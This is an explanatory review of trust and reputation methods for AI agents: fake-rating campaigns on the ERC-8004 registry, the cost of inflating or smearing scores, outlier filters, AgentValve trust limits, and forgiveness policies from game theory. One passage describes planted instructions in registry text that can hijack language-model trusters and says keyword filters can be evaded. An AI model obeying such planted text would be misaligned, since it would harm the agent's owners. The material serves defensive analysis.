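A few groups wrote a large share of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters funded from the same source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On Ethereum, flagged ratings were more common among agents that a customer might choose. Among agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings, compared with 26% of all rated agents. When these agents also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 16 points.

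On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, removing flagged ratings raised the median score by 9 points. Xiong and colleagues think that automated seeding of ratings explains the patterns better than independent reviews do. If the scores were meaningful, an agent's scores on different chains should also be similar, but among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores had almost no correlation (0.05).

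A shared source of funds does not prove fraud. A company that funds its customers' wallets leaves the same trace, as does an exchange from which many people withdraw money, unless the researcher recognises and excludes it. The test also misses a cheat that funds each wallet from a different source, and it cannot flag a prolific rater that acts alone. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents. Liu does not call this malicious. Many ratings in that set concern whether an agent can be reached, which an honest automated service could check in bulk.

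### What it costs to make or ruin a reputation

The registry's average is easy to move because a single rating can be almost any size. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating brings the average to any target *t* if its value is

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to 0.

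Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 only makes an attacker write more of them. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* then takes *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) fake ratings of 100. Suppose two translators have 20 ratings each, with averages of 70 and 98 that match their success rates, and a buyer requires an average of at least 80. The poor translator needs ten fake ratings of 100 to reach 80, but five fake ratings of 0 are enough to push the good one below it. Smearing the good translator takes fewer ratings here because its average is so far above 0.

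A rating typically costs $0.055 in transaction fees on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The ten fake ratings would cost about 3 cents on Base, and the five smears about 1 cent. Most agents have so few ratings that a single top rating would raise the median agent to 90 on all three blockchains. Even the attack in Cheng and Friedman's proof, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base, would cost only about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the copies.

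Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could identify, median total earnings were $0.70 and average total earnings were $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but the sums are tiny, and the researchers did not establish that anyone had lost money through a manipulated score.

### Checks a truster can make

A rating can include a payment reference to show that a deal took place, but 98.7% to 100% of the ratings on the three blockchains had neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. The registry does not verify the references, but a truster can check that the rater's wallet paid the agent's wallet before the rating.

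Payment does not show that the rater is independent. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and the funding test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Nearly all of these payments had happened, since 668 ratings cited a transfer into the escrow account of a single marketplace. Owners may have been paying themselves through the marketplace, or the raters may have been real customers whose wallets shared a funder, and the funding test cannot distinguish the two. A strict payment check would also reject honest ratings for escrow deals, because the escrow account pays sellers at addresses other than their registered ones.

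A seller that buys from itself to earn fake ratings loses only the marketplace's fee. Suppose a translator charges 1 and the fee is 10%. Three fake sales cost 0.30 and give a new identity a beta score of 0.8, after which the seller can take a payment of 1 and disappear. The fee would have to exceed a third of the price to make this unprofitable. Requiring proof of payment works better against false bad ratings, because an attacker has to buy a real job from its rival each time. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread has an escrow contract that automatically posts a rating after each successful settlement. This prevents invented deals, but an owner can still buy from its own agent.

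**Known raters only.** A truster can ignore all raters except those it has reason to trust. This gives it a personal score, which Cheng and Friedman's result does not cover, but it often knows none of the raters. If a truster knows 20 of the 1,000 raters in a market, there is about a 35% chance that it knows none of a translator's 50 raters. The problem is worse in ERC-8004, where *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found a sparse network with few ratings between agents. Known raters can also lie selectively, as in Parhizkar and colleagues' tests.

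Ratings can be averaged meaningfully only if they use the same scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives three sample registry entries: a success rate of 89%, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560. The registry stores these as 89, 560 and 560, which average 403, and a slower agent would score higher. Selecting a single tag helps, but under the tag "review" some raters used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a good rating of 4 looks terrible on the second scale. Quicknode's registry explorer keeps only values from 0 to 100 with tags that describe a score. This filter removes entries such as response times and revenue, but it doesn't remove a fake rating of 100.

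A truster can also use the median instead of the average, so that one extreme value has little effect. An attacker then needs about half of all ratings to control the result, but on BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged raters had written more than 90%. Capping the number of ratings each rater can contribute removes cases such as the 1,181 ratings one wallet gave one agent, but a cheat can get round the cap by using more wallets.

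An agent can look for signs of coordination, such as wallets that share a funder, post the same scores in the same order, or stop all activity after rating. These signs catch simple automated campaigns. A cheat who knows the test can easily vary the scores and timing, so a published test is likely to become less effective.

**Statistical outliers.** Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter in 2004 that needs only the ratings. Teacy and colleagues used a version of it in their comparison with TRAVOS. For each rater, the truster draws the beta curve for that rater's reports about the peer and cuts off the lowest and highest 1%. If the peer's combined score falls outside the remaining range, the truster drops the rater. It then recalculates the score and repeats the test until it has no more raters to drop.

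Suppose ten honest customers have each had 14 successes and six failures with a poor translator, for a score of 0.70. Four fakes then claim 40 successes each, which raises the score to 0.83. A fake's range starts at 0.89, so the truster drops all four and the score returns to 0.70. The filter has three weaknesses:

- The cheat can spread the same 160 successes over 160 names. A rater with one success has a range that starts at 0.10, so the truster drops none of them and the score stays at 0.83.
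- With 15 fakes instead of four, the score is 0.92. The honest customers' range ends at 0.88, so the truster drops them and keeps the fakes, and the score rises to nearly 1.
- Honest complaints can look like outliers. Suppose a translator has done one job for each of 100 customers and 91 succeeded, for a score of 0.902. The range for a customer with one failure ends at 0.90, so the truster drops all nine complaints and the score becomes 0.99. A buyer that stops supervising translators above 0.93 would then stop too early.

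Trusters built on language models face a separate danger because the text attached to a registry entry can contain instructions to the model. Another developer in the discussion thread points out that blockchain records are permanent, so a poisoned one affects every agent that reads it. That developer's remedy deletes known phrases and labels the rest as outside text, but new wording can evade it. As with advisers' reports, it is safer to let ordinary code handle the numbers rather than the model.

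### Limiting what fake ratings can cost

A truster can limit how much money fakes can put at risk instead of trying to remove every fake. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. Its worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users. Zhang and colleagues presented AgentValve in October 2026, which applies a similar idea to payments between AI agents.

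In AgentValve, agents link to peers they trust, and each link has a limit measured in money. A payment goes through only if chains of links from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. If Alice trusts Bob for 10 and Bob trusts Eric for 6, Alice can pay Eric at most 6 through Bob. A contract reserves the capacity until Alice reports on the job. If she is satisfied, the capacity is released and she gains a direct link to Eric worth the amount she paid. If she complains, the reserved capacity is removed from both links. If she doesn't report before a deadline, the capacity is released but she gains no link.

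Fake identities can extend unlimited trust to one another, but an honest buyer's payment can reach them only through a link from an honest agent. If the trust on those links totals 20, at most 20 is at risk at any moment, however many fakes there are. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fakes. The amount at risk stayed constant, but grew 10,000-fold under a policy that let payments rise with public ratings.

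A new seller gets its first capacity from a *TrustRoot*, an agent that the designers assume is honest and that has a limited budget for such links. The seller pays a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. A cheat therefore pays as much as it can steal this way, which matches the price at which a new name stops being profitable in the translation market.

The bound does not cover everything a truster can lose:

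- It applies to one moment. A translator that does ten honest jobs at a price of 1 earns a direct link worth 10, and can then take a payment of 10 and deliver nothing.
- It covers only the payment. The translation buyer loses 4 when a job fails, and only 1 of that is the price.
- It depends on buyers noticing failures in time. If the deadline passes without a complaint, the cheat can use the same capacity again.

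A malicious buyer can keep honest buyers from using capacity by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass. False complaints also destroy capacity between honest agents, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most the amount the attacker has paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum chain length.

The larger obstacle today is that agents have too few links to one another. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. No combination of chains of links could carry 44 of them, and only 50 went through even under the loosest limits they reported. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, all 100 went through. At Ethereum's fees, approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for very small jobs.

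### Changes to the standard

One change in the version of ERC-8004 that went live helps with payment checks. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows the January 2026 revision, verifies the wallet an agent names for payments. If no other agent shares that wallet, a truster can be more confident that a payment to it went to the agent.

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and recommend further changes for the next revision. They want a public list that fixes the unit and range of each tag, a median or similar average, a limit on each rater's influence, and a reference to a verifiable deal in every rating. They also want a default filter that groups raters by funder, and a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence, such as a deposit that the rater loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. A reply earlier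 in the *ERC-8004* discussion argues that a simple bond with no way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses.

Other developers have proposed additions instead of changes. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* lets a truster publish whom it endorses and whom it refuses to rely on. A refusal overrides other agents' endorsements only in that truster's own decisions, so a stranger with fake identities cannot use refusals to shut a peer out of the market. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* combines an agent's ratings from several blockchains and keeps penalties on record even if the agent unlinks the penalised identity. It also halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight from 1,024 ratings upwards. This is sensible if the ratings are honest, but a cheat can post 1,024 ratings for less than $3 at the median fee on Base.

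## Cutting off a peer after a single failure

Even a good peer fails sometimes, and the truster must then decide whether to deal with it again. The harshest policy is the *single-failure rule*, under which the truster permanently excludes a peer after its first failure. In Jonker and Treur's terms, this is an update function whose value falls to its minimum after one bad outcome and stays there. A peer with 1,000 successes and one failure therefore ends up with the same value as a peer that failed its first job.

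Game theorists call the equivalent policy *grim trigger*. *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2004) defines a version in which a player cooperates until either side cheats and then cheats in every later round. A truster in an open market can instead stop dealing with the peer and find another.

### Why the threat works and how accidents ruin it

Slantchev's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each a round and two cheats get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Against grim trigger, cheating gains 1 immediately and costs 1 in every later round. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one, which may simply be the probability that there is a next round. The later losses are then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ), and cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

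δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2.

A shorter punishment can deter almost as well. If it lasts *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δ^*k* ≥ 1. In this game, one round is never enough, two are enough when δ is at least about 0.62, and three are enough when δ is at least about 0.54.

In the translation market, cheating a buyer pays only if the translator expects fewer than three more jobs from that buyer, so permanent exclusion deters any translator whose δ is at least 0.75. A suspension of four jobs is enough if δ is 0.9, and seven jobs if δ is 0.8. Permanent exclusion is necessary only for a translator that is barely patient enough to be honest, with a δ at or just above 0.75.

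These calculations assume that nobody fails by accident. If each of two players accidentally fails in 2% of rounds, a round passes without an accident with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, so the first accident comes after about 25 rounds on average. Under grim trigger, the players then cheat each other in every remaining round. If the relationship could have lasted 1,000 rounds, they would spend about 975 of them cheating each other because of one accident.

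In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) calculated how much this loses in a game that lasts eight rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the other player 8. An accident turns a player's intended move into its opposite. The table shows a player's expected total when both players follow the same policy.

| Policy of both players | No accidents | Accidents in 1 move in 16 | Accidents in 1 move in 8 |
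| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 48 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| Tit for tat (copy the other's last move) | 48 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| Payback | 48 | 42.9 | 38.8 |

Under Payback, a player who has cheated must cooperate in the next round while the victim cheats once, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim recovers its loss, so the punishment transfers value between the players instead of destroying it, whereas grim trigger punishes both players.

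Accidents also weaken grim trigger as a threat, since a player who expects the relationship to collapse soon has less to lose by cheating. When cooperation gives the other player only 1.5 times what the cooperator gives up and one move in eight goes wrong, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.91, while Payback needs only 0.85. The game's δ was 0.875, so two players could sustain cooperation with Payback but not with grim trigger.

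### What the rule earns in the translation market

A good translator fails one job in 50, so under the single-failure rule it lasts 50 jobs on average. A poor one lasts 3.3. For each stranger that the buyer takes on, it therefore gives an average of 0.3 × 50 = 15 jobs to good translators and 0.7 × 3.3 = 2.3 jobs to poor ones. Its average profit in the long run is

(15 × 0.90 − 2.3 × 0.50) / 17.3 = 0.71 a job.

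The buyer would earn 0.90 with a good translator that it never dropped. Dropping translators after one failure gets rid of poor ones quickly, but the buyer also keeps losing good ones and has to search through poor ones again to replace them.

Allowing a second failure raises the buyer's long-run average earnings per job only if finding a new translator costs something. Under this rule, good translators last 100 jobs on average and poor ones 6.7, both twice as long as before, so each kind does the same share of the work but the buyer searches half as often. If each search costs 1, the buyer earns 0.65 a job when it excludes a translator at the first failure and 0.68 when it excludes at the second.

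The single-failure rule works better as an entrance test. In the ten-job trial described earlier, the buyer rejects a stranger after one failure but keeps the first translator that passes, even if it fails later. That translator has a 93% chance of being a good one, so the buyer earns about 0.80 per job in the long run.

If a buyer tolerates any number of failures after the trial, a cheat has an incentive to pass the trial and then stop doing honest work. A translator could do ten honest jobs, which earn the buyer 10, and then send only worthless text. Three worthless jobs would cost the buyer more than it had earned. The buyer therefore needs a limit on failures after the trial too, but a looser one than during it.

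### How much one failure should count

A failure in this market is 15 times likelier from a poor translator than from a good one, and a success is 1.4 times likelier from a good one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the odds that the translator is good are therefore

(3/7) × 1.4^*r* / 15^*s*.

The next job is profitable on average if the translator has at least a 36% chance of being good. After eight successes and one failure, that chance is 30% and the expected success rate is 0.783. After nine successes and one failure, the chance is 37% and the rate is 0.804. A buyer that knows the mix of translators and considers only the next deal therefore drops a translator whose first failure comes before its ninth success. It tolerates a second failure after 17 successes and a third after 25.

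A buyer that looks further ahead reaches the same cut-off if strangers are plentiful and cost nothing to find. It should drop any translator that is less likely to be good than a stranger. A stranger has a 30% chance of being good, while a translator with eight successes and one failure has a 29.7% chance.

The table compares this Bayesian rule with simpler ones. It assumes that searching is free and that a translator's reliability never changes.

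| When the buyer drops a translator | Average profit per job in the long run | Profit from the first 100 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First failure | 0.71 | 64 |
| Second failure | 0.71 | 60 |
| Two failures in a row | 0.88 | 48 |
| Any failure in the first ten jobs, then never | 0.80 | 70 |
| Any failure in the first ten jobs, then two in a row | 0.89 | 75 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.90 | 76 |

The Bayesian rule reaches 0.90 because about 82% of good translators never fall below its cut-off, while every poor one eventually does. The buyer therefore ends up finding a good translator and keeping it. Waiting for two failures in a row is nearly as good in the long run, since a good translator fails twice in a row only once in about 2,550 jobs. But a poor one then lasts 14 jobs, which is a lot for a buyer with only 100 to place. A buyer that is strict at first and tolerant later gets almost the full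 benefit of the Bayesian rule without knowing the exact mix of translators.

Under the Bayesian rule, a translator with 100 successes could then fail 13 times in a row before the buyer dropped it. The buyer would lose 52, compared with 4 under the single-failure rule. The calculation assumes that every translator is either good or poor, so it treats a long run of failures as bad luck for a translator that is probably good.

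The buyer can correct this by allowing for a third possibility, that the translator has stopped delivering. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 before each job. One failure by a translator with a long good record raises that chance to about 5%, and the next job is still worth giving. A second failure in a row raises it to 72%, and the buyer should stop using the translator.

### Thresholds that exclude for good by accident

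A truster may apply something close to the single-failure rule without having chosen it. Under the beta formula with the uniform start, a peer with *s* failures needs 4*s* + 3 successes to reach a trust value of 0.8. If a buyer requires 0.8, a translator with three to six successes falls below the threshold at its first failure. The translator could then repair its record only by doing more jobs for the buyer, who no longer hires it, so the exclusion is permanent unless the buyer has another source of evidence or forgets old failures.

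A translator that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 0.50 a job to the buyer. If the buyer tries it for three jobs and then applies the threshold, there is a 52% chance that the buyer drops it because its first failure comes before its seventh success. The buyer drops 13% of good translators for the same reason.

Higher thresholds bring the policy closer to the single-failure rule. The table shows how many successes a peer needs for the truster to keep it after one failure.

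| Possible loss compared with possible gain | Threshold | Successes needed without a failure | Successes needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 times | 0.90 | 8 | 17 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 98 | 197 |

A peer that fails once in 200 deals on average is 99.5% reliable, so it is worth using at a threshold of 0.99. But it has a 63% chance of failing before its 197th success, so the truster would exclude most such peers. To avoid this, a designer can keep the threshold for ordinary deals but give rejected peers another way to produce evidence, such as supervised jobs.

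### When one failure should be enough

Permanently excluding a peer after one failure makes sense when a good peer cannot fail in that way by accident. The ratio that was 15 for a bad translation then becomes infinite, and no number of earlier successes can outweigh the failure. A truster should therefore record different kinds of failure separately. Any translator could mistranslate a paragraph, but one that sells the buyer's confidential document to a competitor has almost certainly done so on purpose.

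The case for cutting off a peer after a single failure is strongest when the breach is deliberate and leaves proof that nobody can forge. Proof-of-stake networks such as Ethereum use this kind of proof for *slashing*. Each validator, a participant that helps to confirm transactions, locks up a deposit and signs its messages with a private key. If it signs two conflicting blocks for the same position in the chain, anyone can verify the breach from the two signatures. The protocol then destroys part of the deposit and permanently removes the validator. A validator that only goes offline loses a small amount and can carry on, because the cause could be a power cut.

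Even this proof doesn't establish intent. Some operators have lost deposits because they ran a backup machine with the same key while the main one was still working. The rule is still workable because careful operators can prevent the mistake and one false accusation cannot trigger the penalty. Losing the deposit also partly makes up for the weakness of exclusion, since a removed operator can usually start again with a new key.

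A very large possible loss is another reason to exclude a peer after one failure. If the loss from a failure is 999 times the gain from a success, the truster needs a reliability of 0.999. Under the beta formula, restoring trust after one failure would take nearly 2,000 successes, so in practice the peer would never regain it. However, exclusion can only prevent further losses, not the first. For a peer with access to the truster's bank account, a withdrawal limit would protect the truster more than a strict rule about failures.

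The rule is also easy to understand, and it gives a cheat no tolerated failures to exploit. A peer that knows how many failures a buyer tolerates can fail that often on purpose. If the buyer drops translators only after two failures in a row, a translator can send worthless text for every second job. It would earn an average of 0.625 a job instead of 0.25, and the buyer would lose an average of 1.50. A buyer that tolerates isolated failures should therefore also check the overall success rate.

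### When many raters share their complaints

The single-failure rule excludes far more good peers when trusters share their reports. If 100 raters each report on an honest peer that never fails, and each report has a 1% chance of being a false complaint, the peer has only a 0.99^100 = 37% chance of keeping a clean record, so the rule excludes 63% of such peers. If good translators also fail 2% of jobs by accident, it excludes 95% of them. The buyer then has few good translators left to hire, even though only a small share of each one's customers complained.

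One false rating, which takes little effort to submit, is enough for an enemy to remove a rival from the whole market, even if the rival has made no mistakes. Under the beta formula, removing a peer with a long record would take many false ratings.

Allowing a fixed number of complaints only postpones the problem. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) studied a large population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round. Each player's public record counts how often that player has cheated, including cooperative moves recorded as cheating because of noise. Two players cooperate only if both their counts are below *K*, and a player whose count reaches *K* has a bad record forever.

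With any fixed *K*, almost every player ends up with a bad record if it plays long enough. At a noise level of 2%, a player that always tries to cooperate collects *K* marks in about 50*K* rounds. With a *K* of 10, that takes 500 rounds, which a busy software service could play in a day. But a very high *K* would let a player with a clean record cheat freely until it had *K* marks.

There is a further difficulty, because the record doesn't separate justified cheating from unjustified. A player who refuses to cooperate with a bad partner gets a mark for it, just like a player who cheats a good one. Clark and colleagues prove that the system can sustain cooperation among long-lived players with little noise only in some games. If *g* is the gain from cheating a cooperator and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a cheat, both measured against a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for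 mutual cheating, the condition is

*g* < *l* / (1 + *l*).

Even then, at most *l* / (1 + *l*) of players cooperate in the limit, which is 71% if *l* is 2.5. A public record for software agents could avoid some of this loss by listing refusals to deal separately from failures to deliver.

Counting complaints as a share of jobs works much better than counting them in total. If 100 customers each give a translator one job, with 2% accidental failures and 1% false complaints, a good translator gets about three complaints and a poor one about 31. Excluding translators with ten or more complaints per 100 jobs would remove nearly every poor translator but only about one good one in 1,000.

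### What people do when failures may be accidents

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people in the United States played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner had cheated on purpose. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session.

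The researchers measured two kinds of tolerance. *Leniency* is continuing to cooperate after a partner first defects, and *forgiveness* is cooperating again after punishing the partner. The table gives the results for sessions in which cooperating gained the partner 8 points.

| | No accidents | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
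| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Many players said afterwards that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and changed their behaviour only after two or three defections. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that generosity explained this leniency, since how much players gave away in a separate game at the end of the session did not predict how lenient they were.

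They also estimated which strategies the players were using and calculated what each strategy would earn, on average, against that mix of opponents.

| Strategy | Partner gets 3 | Partner gets 4 | Partner gets 5 | Partner gets 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop cooperating after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Stop after three rounds in a row with a defection | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
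| Punish once after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Always cheat | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

Where cooperation was worth most, stopping after one defection earned about a fifth less than the most successful tolerant strategy that players used. But when the partner got only 3 points for each 2 the cooperator gave up, stopping after one defection beat the tolerant strategies. About 43% of the players in that setting used strategies that never started cooperating on their own, so a defection was much more likely to be deliberate. The right amount of tolerance therefore depends on who the other players are, as it does in the translation market.

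A cheat can exploit tolerant players. In the three settings where cooperation worked, the best strategy in theory was to defect in the first round and then play one of the tolerant strategies. The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3%, 0.9% and 0.2% less than this as the value of cooperation rose, but the estimates suggest that hardly anyone defected first and then played tolerantly. Software that can try thousands of strategies is more likely than people to find this one.

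FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded. The result may not apply to markets, though. The players could not switch partners, so giving up on one meant losing all cooperation until the game ended. A buyer with many translators to choose from loses much less by giving up on one.

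### Suspension, probation and compensation

A truster can respond to a single failure by suspending the peer for a limited time. In *Trust Evaluation and Establishment for Multi-Agent Systems* (Aref, 2018), a truster does this immediately after any unsatisfactory deal, whatever the peer's previous record. Meanwhile, other agents' reports show whether the failure was an accident or a change in behaviour. The truster also temporarily stops using an adviser whose recommendation turns out to be wrong.

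Aref intends the length of the suspension to depend on the harm done. The suspension grows by

basic interval × (value of the failed deal − lowest possible value).

As printed, this formula suspends a peer for longer after a small failure than after a large one. In the simulation, deals were worth between −10 and 10 and the basic interval was 100 steps. The worst possible deal therefore leads to no suspension, while a mildly disappointing deal worth 2 adds 1,200 steps, longer than the whole simulation. Multiplying the interval by the shortfall, meaning the value the truster expected minus the value it received, would correct this.

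Aref's simulations had 100 peers and 100 trusters. In the hardest tests, 90% of the peers misbehaved, either at random or by building up a good record and then cheating once in every five deals. The model with suspension chose reliable peers more often than PATROL-F, an earlier model that also combines several sources of evidence. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from suspension.

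Suspension discourages deliberate cheating, but it doesn't improve a poor translator, and the truster learns nothing from it unless others report on the peer in the meantime. *Probation* produces evidence because the peer keeps working under supervision. In the translation market, one failure cancels about eight successes, so eight successful supervised jobs restore the buyer's trust to roughly its earlier level. A good translator passes such a probation 85% of the time and a poor one 6% of the time. Probation is most useful when translators are scarce. When they are plentiful, a buyer may do better by giving the supervised jobs to a stranger, who is more likely to be good than a translator that failed its first job.

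A truster can also continue at lower risk by offering smaller jobs. Under the limit described earlier, the buyer never risks more on a job than it has already earned from that translator, plus 0.40. This limit falls after a failure, so the buyer doesn't have to decide separately when to forgive and when to exclude. If a translator has earned the buyer 6 and then fails a job of the usual size, the buyer can lose at most 2.40 on the next one, so it offers a job 60% of the usual size. If the buyer had risked the whole limit on the failed job, the translator gets no more work.

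The buyer can also make a translator pay to come back, much as Payback does. It could ask for one free job after a failure and exclude the translator permanently if it fails again. Giving up a price of 1 has the same effect as the entry fee calculated earlier. A good translator expects a profit of 11.50 if it accepts, and a poor one expects to lose 0.17, so only the good one has a reason to return. This works if translators know how good they are and cannot take a new name. The free job also gives a dishonest buyer a reason to reject good work, because every false complaint would bring it a free translation.

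## Combining the sources and choosing a policy

A truster often has several kinds of evidence about a peer, such as its own dealings with that peer, an adviser's report and a public score. It needs a rule for weighing them and must decide which are worth obtaining.

### Own experience against other agents' reports

In *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information*, Fullam and Barber (2007) had a truster learn from its earnings how much to rely on its own dealings with a peer and how much on other agents' reports. The truster kept a separate estimate from each source and chose among five weightings of the two. A peer's results varied around an average of 5, 8, 12 or 15, with a standard deviation of 10. Reports varied around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in some runs and 10 in others. In nearly every case, the truster earned as much as it would have using only the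 better source.

Which source is better depends heavily on the quality of the reports. A report with an error of 0.1 gives the peer's average as precisely as 10,000 dealings would, so the truster can learn almost nothing more from its own dealings. A report with an error of 10 is worth only one dealing, so the truster's own record is the better source from the second dealing on.

Fullam went on to merge the two estimates in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems* (2007), and found the result more accurate than either one. Merging helps most when the sources are about equally good. Averaging two independent estimates with the same error reduces the error by 29%, but if the truster has had ten dealings and the report is only as informative as one, merging reduces the error by less than 5%. The thesis also gives a method for deciding which information to buy when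 reports cost money.

### FIRE: four sources in one formula

FIRE, the model that introduced references supplied by the peer, was designed for markets where any source may be missing. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, combined four:

- the truster's direct experience;
- trust based on a relationship, such as having the same owner;
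- reports from witnesses, which are advisers that the truster finds by asking around;
- references that the peer presents.

A truster that has just joined has no experience of its own. If it also has no relationship with the peer and can't find a witness in time, references are the only source left.

Each source *K* gives a value *T*ₖ. The designer sets a weight *W*ₖ for the source, and the model calculates a reliability ρₖ between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of ratings and falls when they disagree. The combined value is

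*T* = sum of (*W*ₖ × ρₖ × *T*ₖ) / sum of (*W*ₖ × ρₖ).

A missing source has a reliability of 0 and drops out.

The fixed weights limit what a liar can gain by claiming a lot of experience. Suppose the weights are 2 for own experience, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references, and all three sources are fully reliable. Witnesses then determine 29% of the result, however many dealings they claim. But the weight of the truster's own experience doesn't grow with the number of dealings either, so it can never override the other sources. Suppose a translator has completed 1,000 jobs for the buyer without a failure and has perfect references, but witnesses rate it at 0.30. Its trust value is (2 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 3.5 = 0.80, so false witnesses can keep a flawless translator at the buyer's threshold for as long as they keep lying. If the buyer pooled the counts instead, and the witnesses reported three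 successes in ten, the trust value would be 0.99.

In simulations, trusters using FIRE chose better suppliers than those using SPORAS, a central rating system, or no trust model. FIRE also did better than versions of itself that used only one or two of the sources, and adding references made it much more robust. SPORAS did worse because raters saw the same supplier differently, and it combined their views into one score.

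Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, the thesis behind the model, describes how the simulated market changed. In separate experiments:

- up to 2% of suppliers left and were replaced after each round;
- up to 5% of customers did so;
- suppliers had a 10% chance per round of becoming slightly better or worse;
- suppliers had a 5% chance per round of switching to a different type altogether.

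Other experiments moved suppliers or customers to new locations, and a final one combined all the changes. Huynh and colleagues report that FIRE responded effectively to these changes. The thesis also adds a measure of each reporter's credibility and a way to learn the weights *W*ₖ from how well each source has predicted results, which would lower the influence of the lying witnesses in the example above.

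### What the testbed competitions rewarded

The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed let researchers' agents compete in a common market. Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues describe its rules in *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*. Each agent appraises paintings for clients and knows some artistic periods better than others. It can buy opinions from its competitors, who may do careless work or send nothing, and it can buy information about how reliable they are. The most accurate appraisers win more clients.

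After each appraisal, the simulator reveals the painting's true value, so an agent learns exactly how good every opinion was. It also deals with the same few competitors repeatedly. With ten competitors and 100 rounds, an agent that buys one opinion from each competitor in every round collects 100 results about each. Paying for other agents' views of a competitor soon adds little to such a record, so these rules favour direct experience.

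The agent that Teacy and colleagues later built beat the finalists of both competitions by working out what it could learn from each purchase. In separate tests, Fullam and Barber found that agents that learned their strategies did better than agents with naive ones. They also point out that when agents share reputations, how an agent treats one partner can affect how others treat it, so it cannot consider each relationship separately.

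Success in the ART testbed is good evidence that an agent can learn about a small group of regular partners, but little evidence that it can choose well among strangers. A competition with thousands of suppliers, each met once, would have rewarded different skills.

### Switching between models

Different conditions favour different models, so a truster could learn when to switch between them. Lygizou and Kalles (*Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions*, 2024) tried this with FIRE and their own model, CA, in a simulated market similar to the one used to test FIRE.

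In CA, the peer decides whether it is fit for a job. The truster announces the job, and each peer takes it only if its own estimate *w* of its chance of success is at or above a threshold. After a success or a failure, the peer changes *w* to

*w* + α(1 − *w*) or *w* − β(1 − *w*),

respectively, and never lets it fall below 0. The choice of α and β matters a great deal. If they are equal, even a translator that succeeds 70% of the time will become more and more confident. When the steps are small, setting β to four times α makes *w* rise on average only if the translator succeeds more than 80% of the time, which is the translation buyer's threshold.

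CA needs no reports, so nobody can mislead it with false ones. But a dishonest peer has no reason to follow the rule and can accept every job, so the model protects a truster only from peers that are honest but incompetent.

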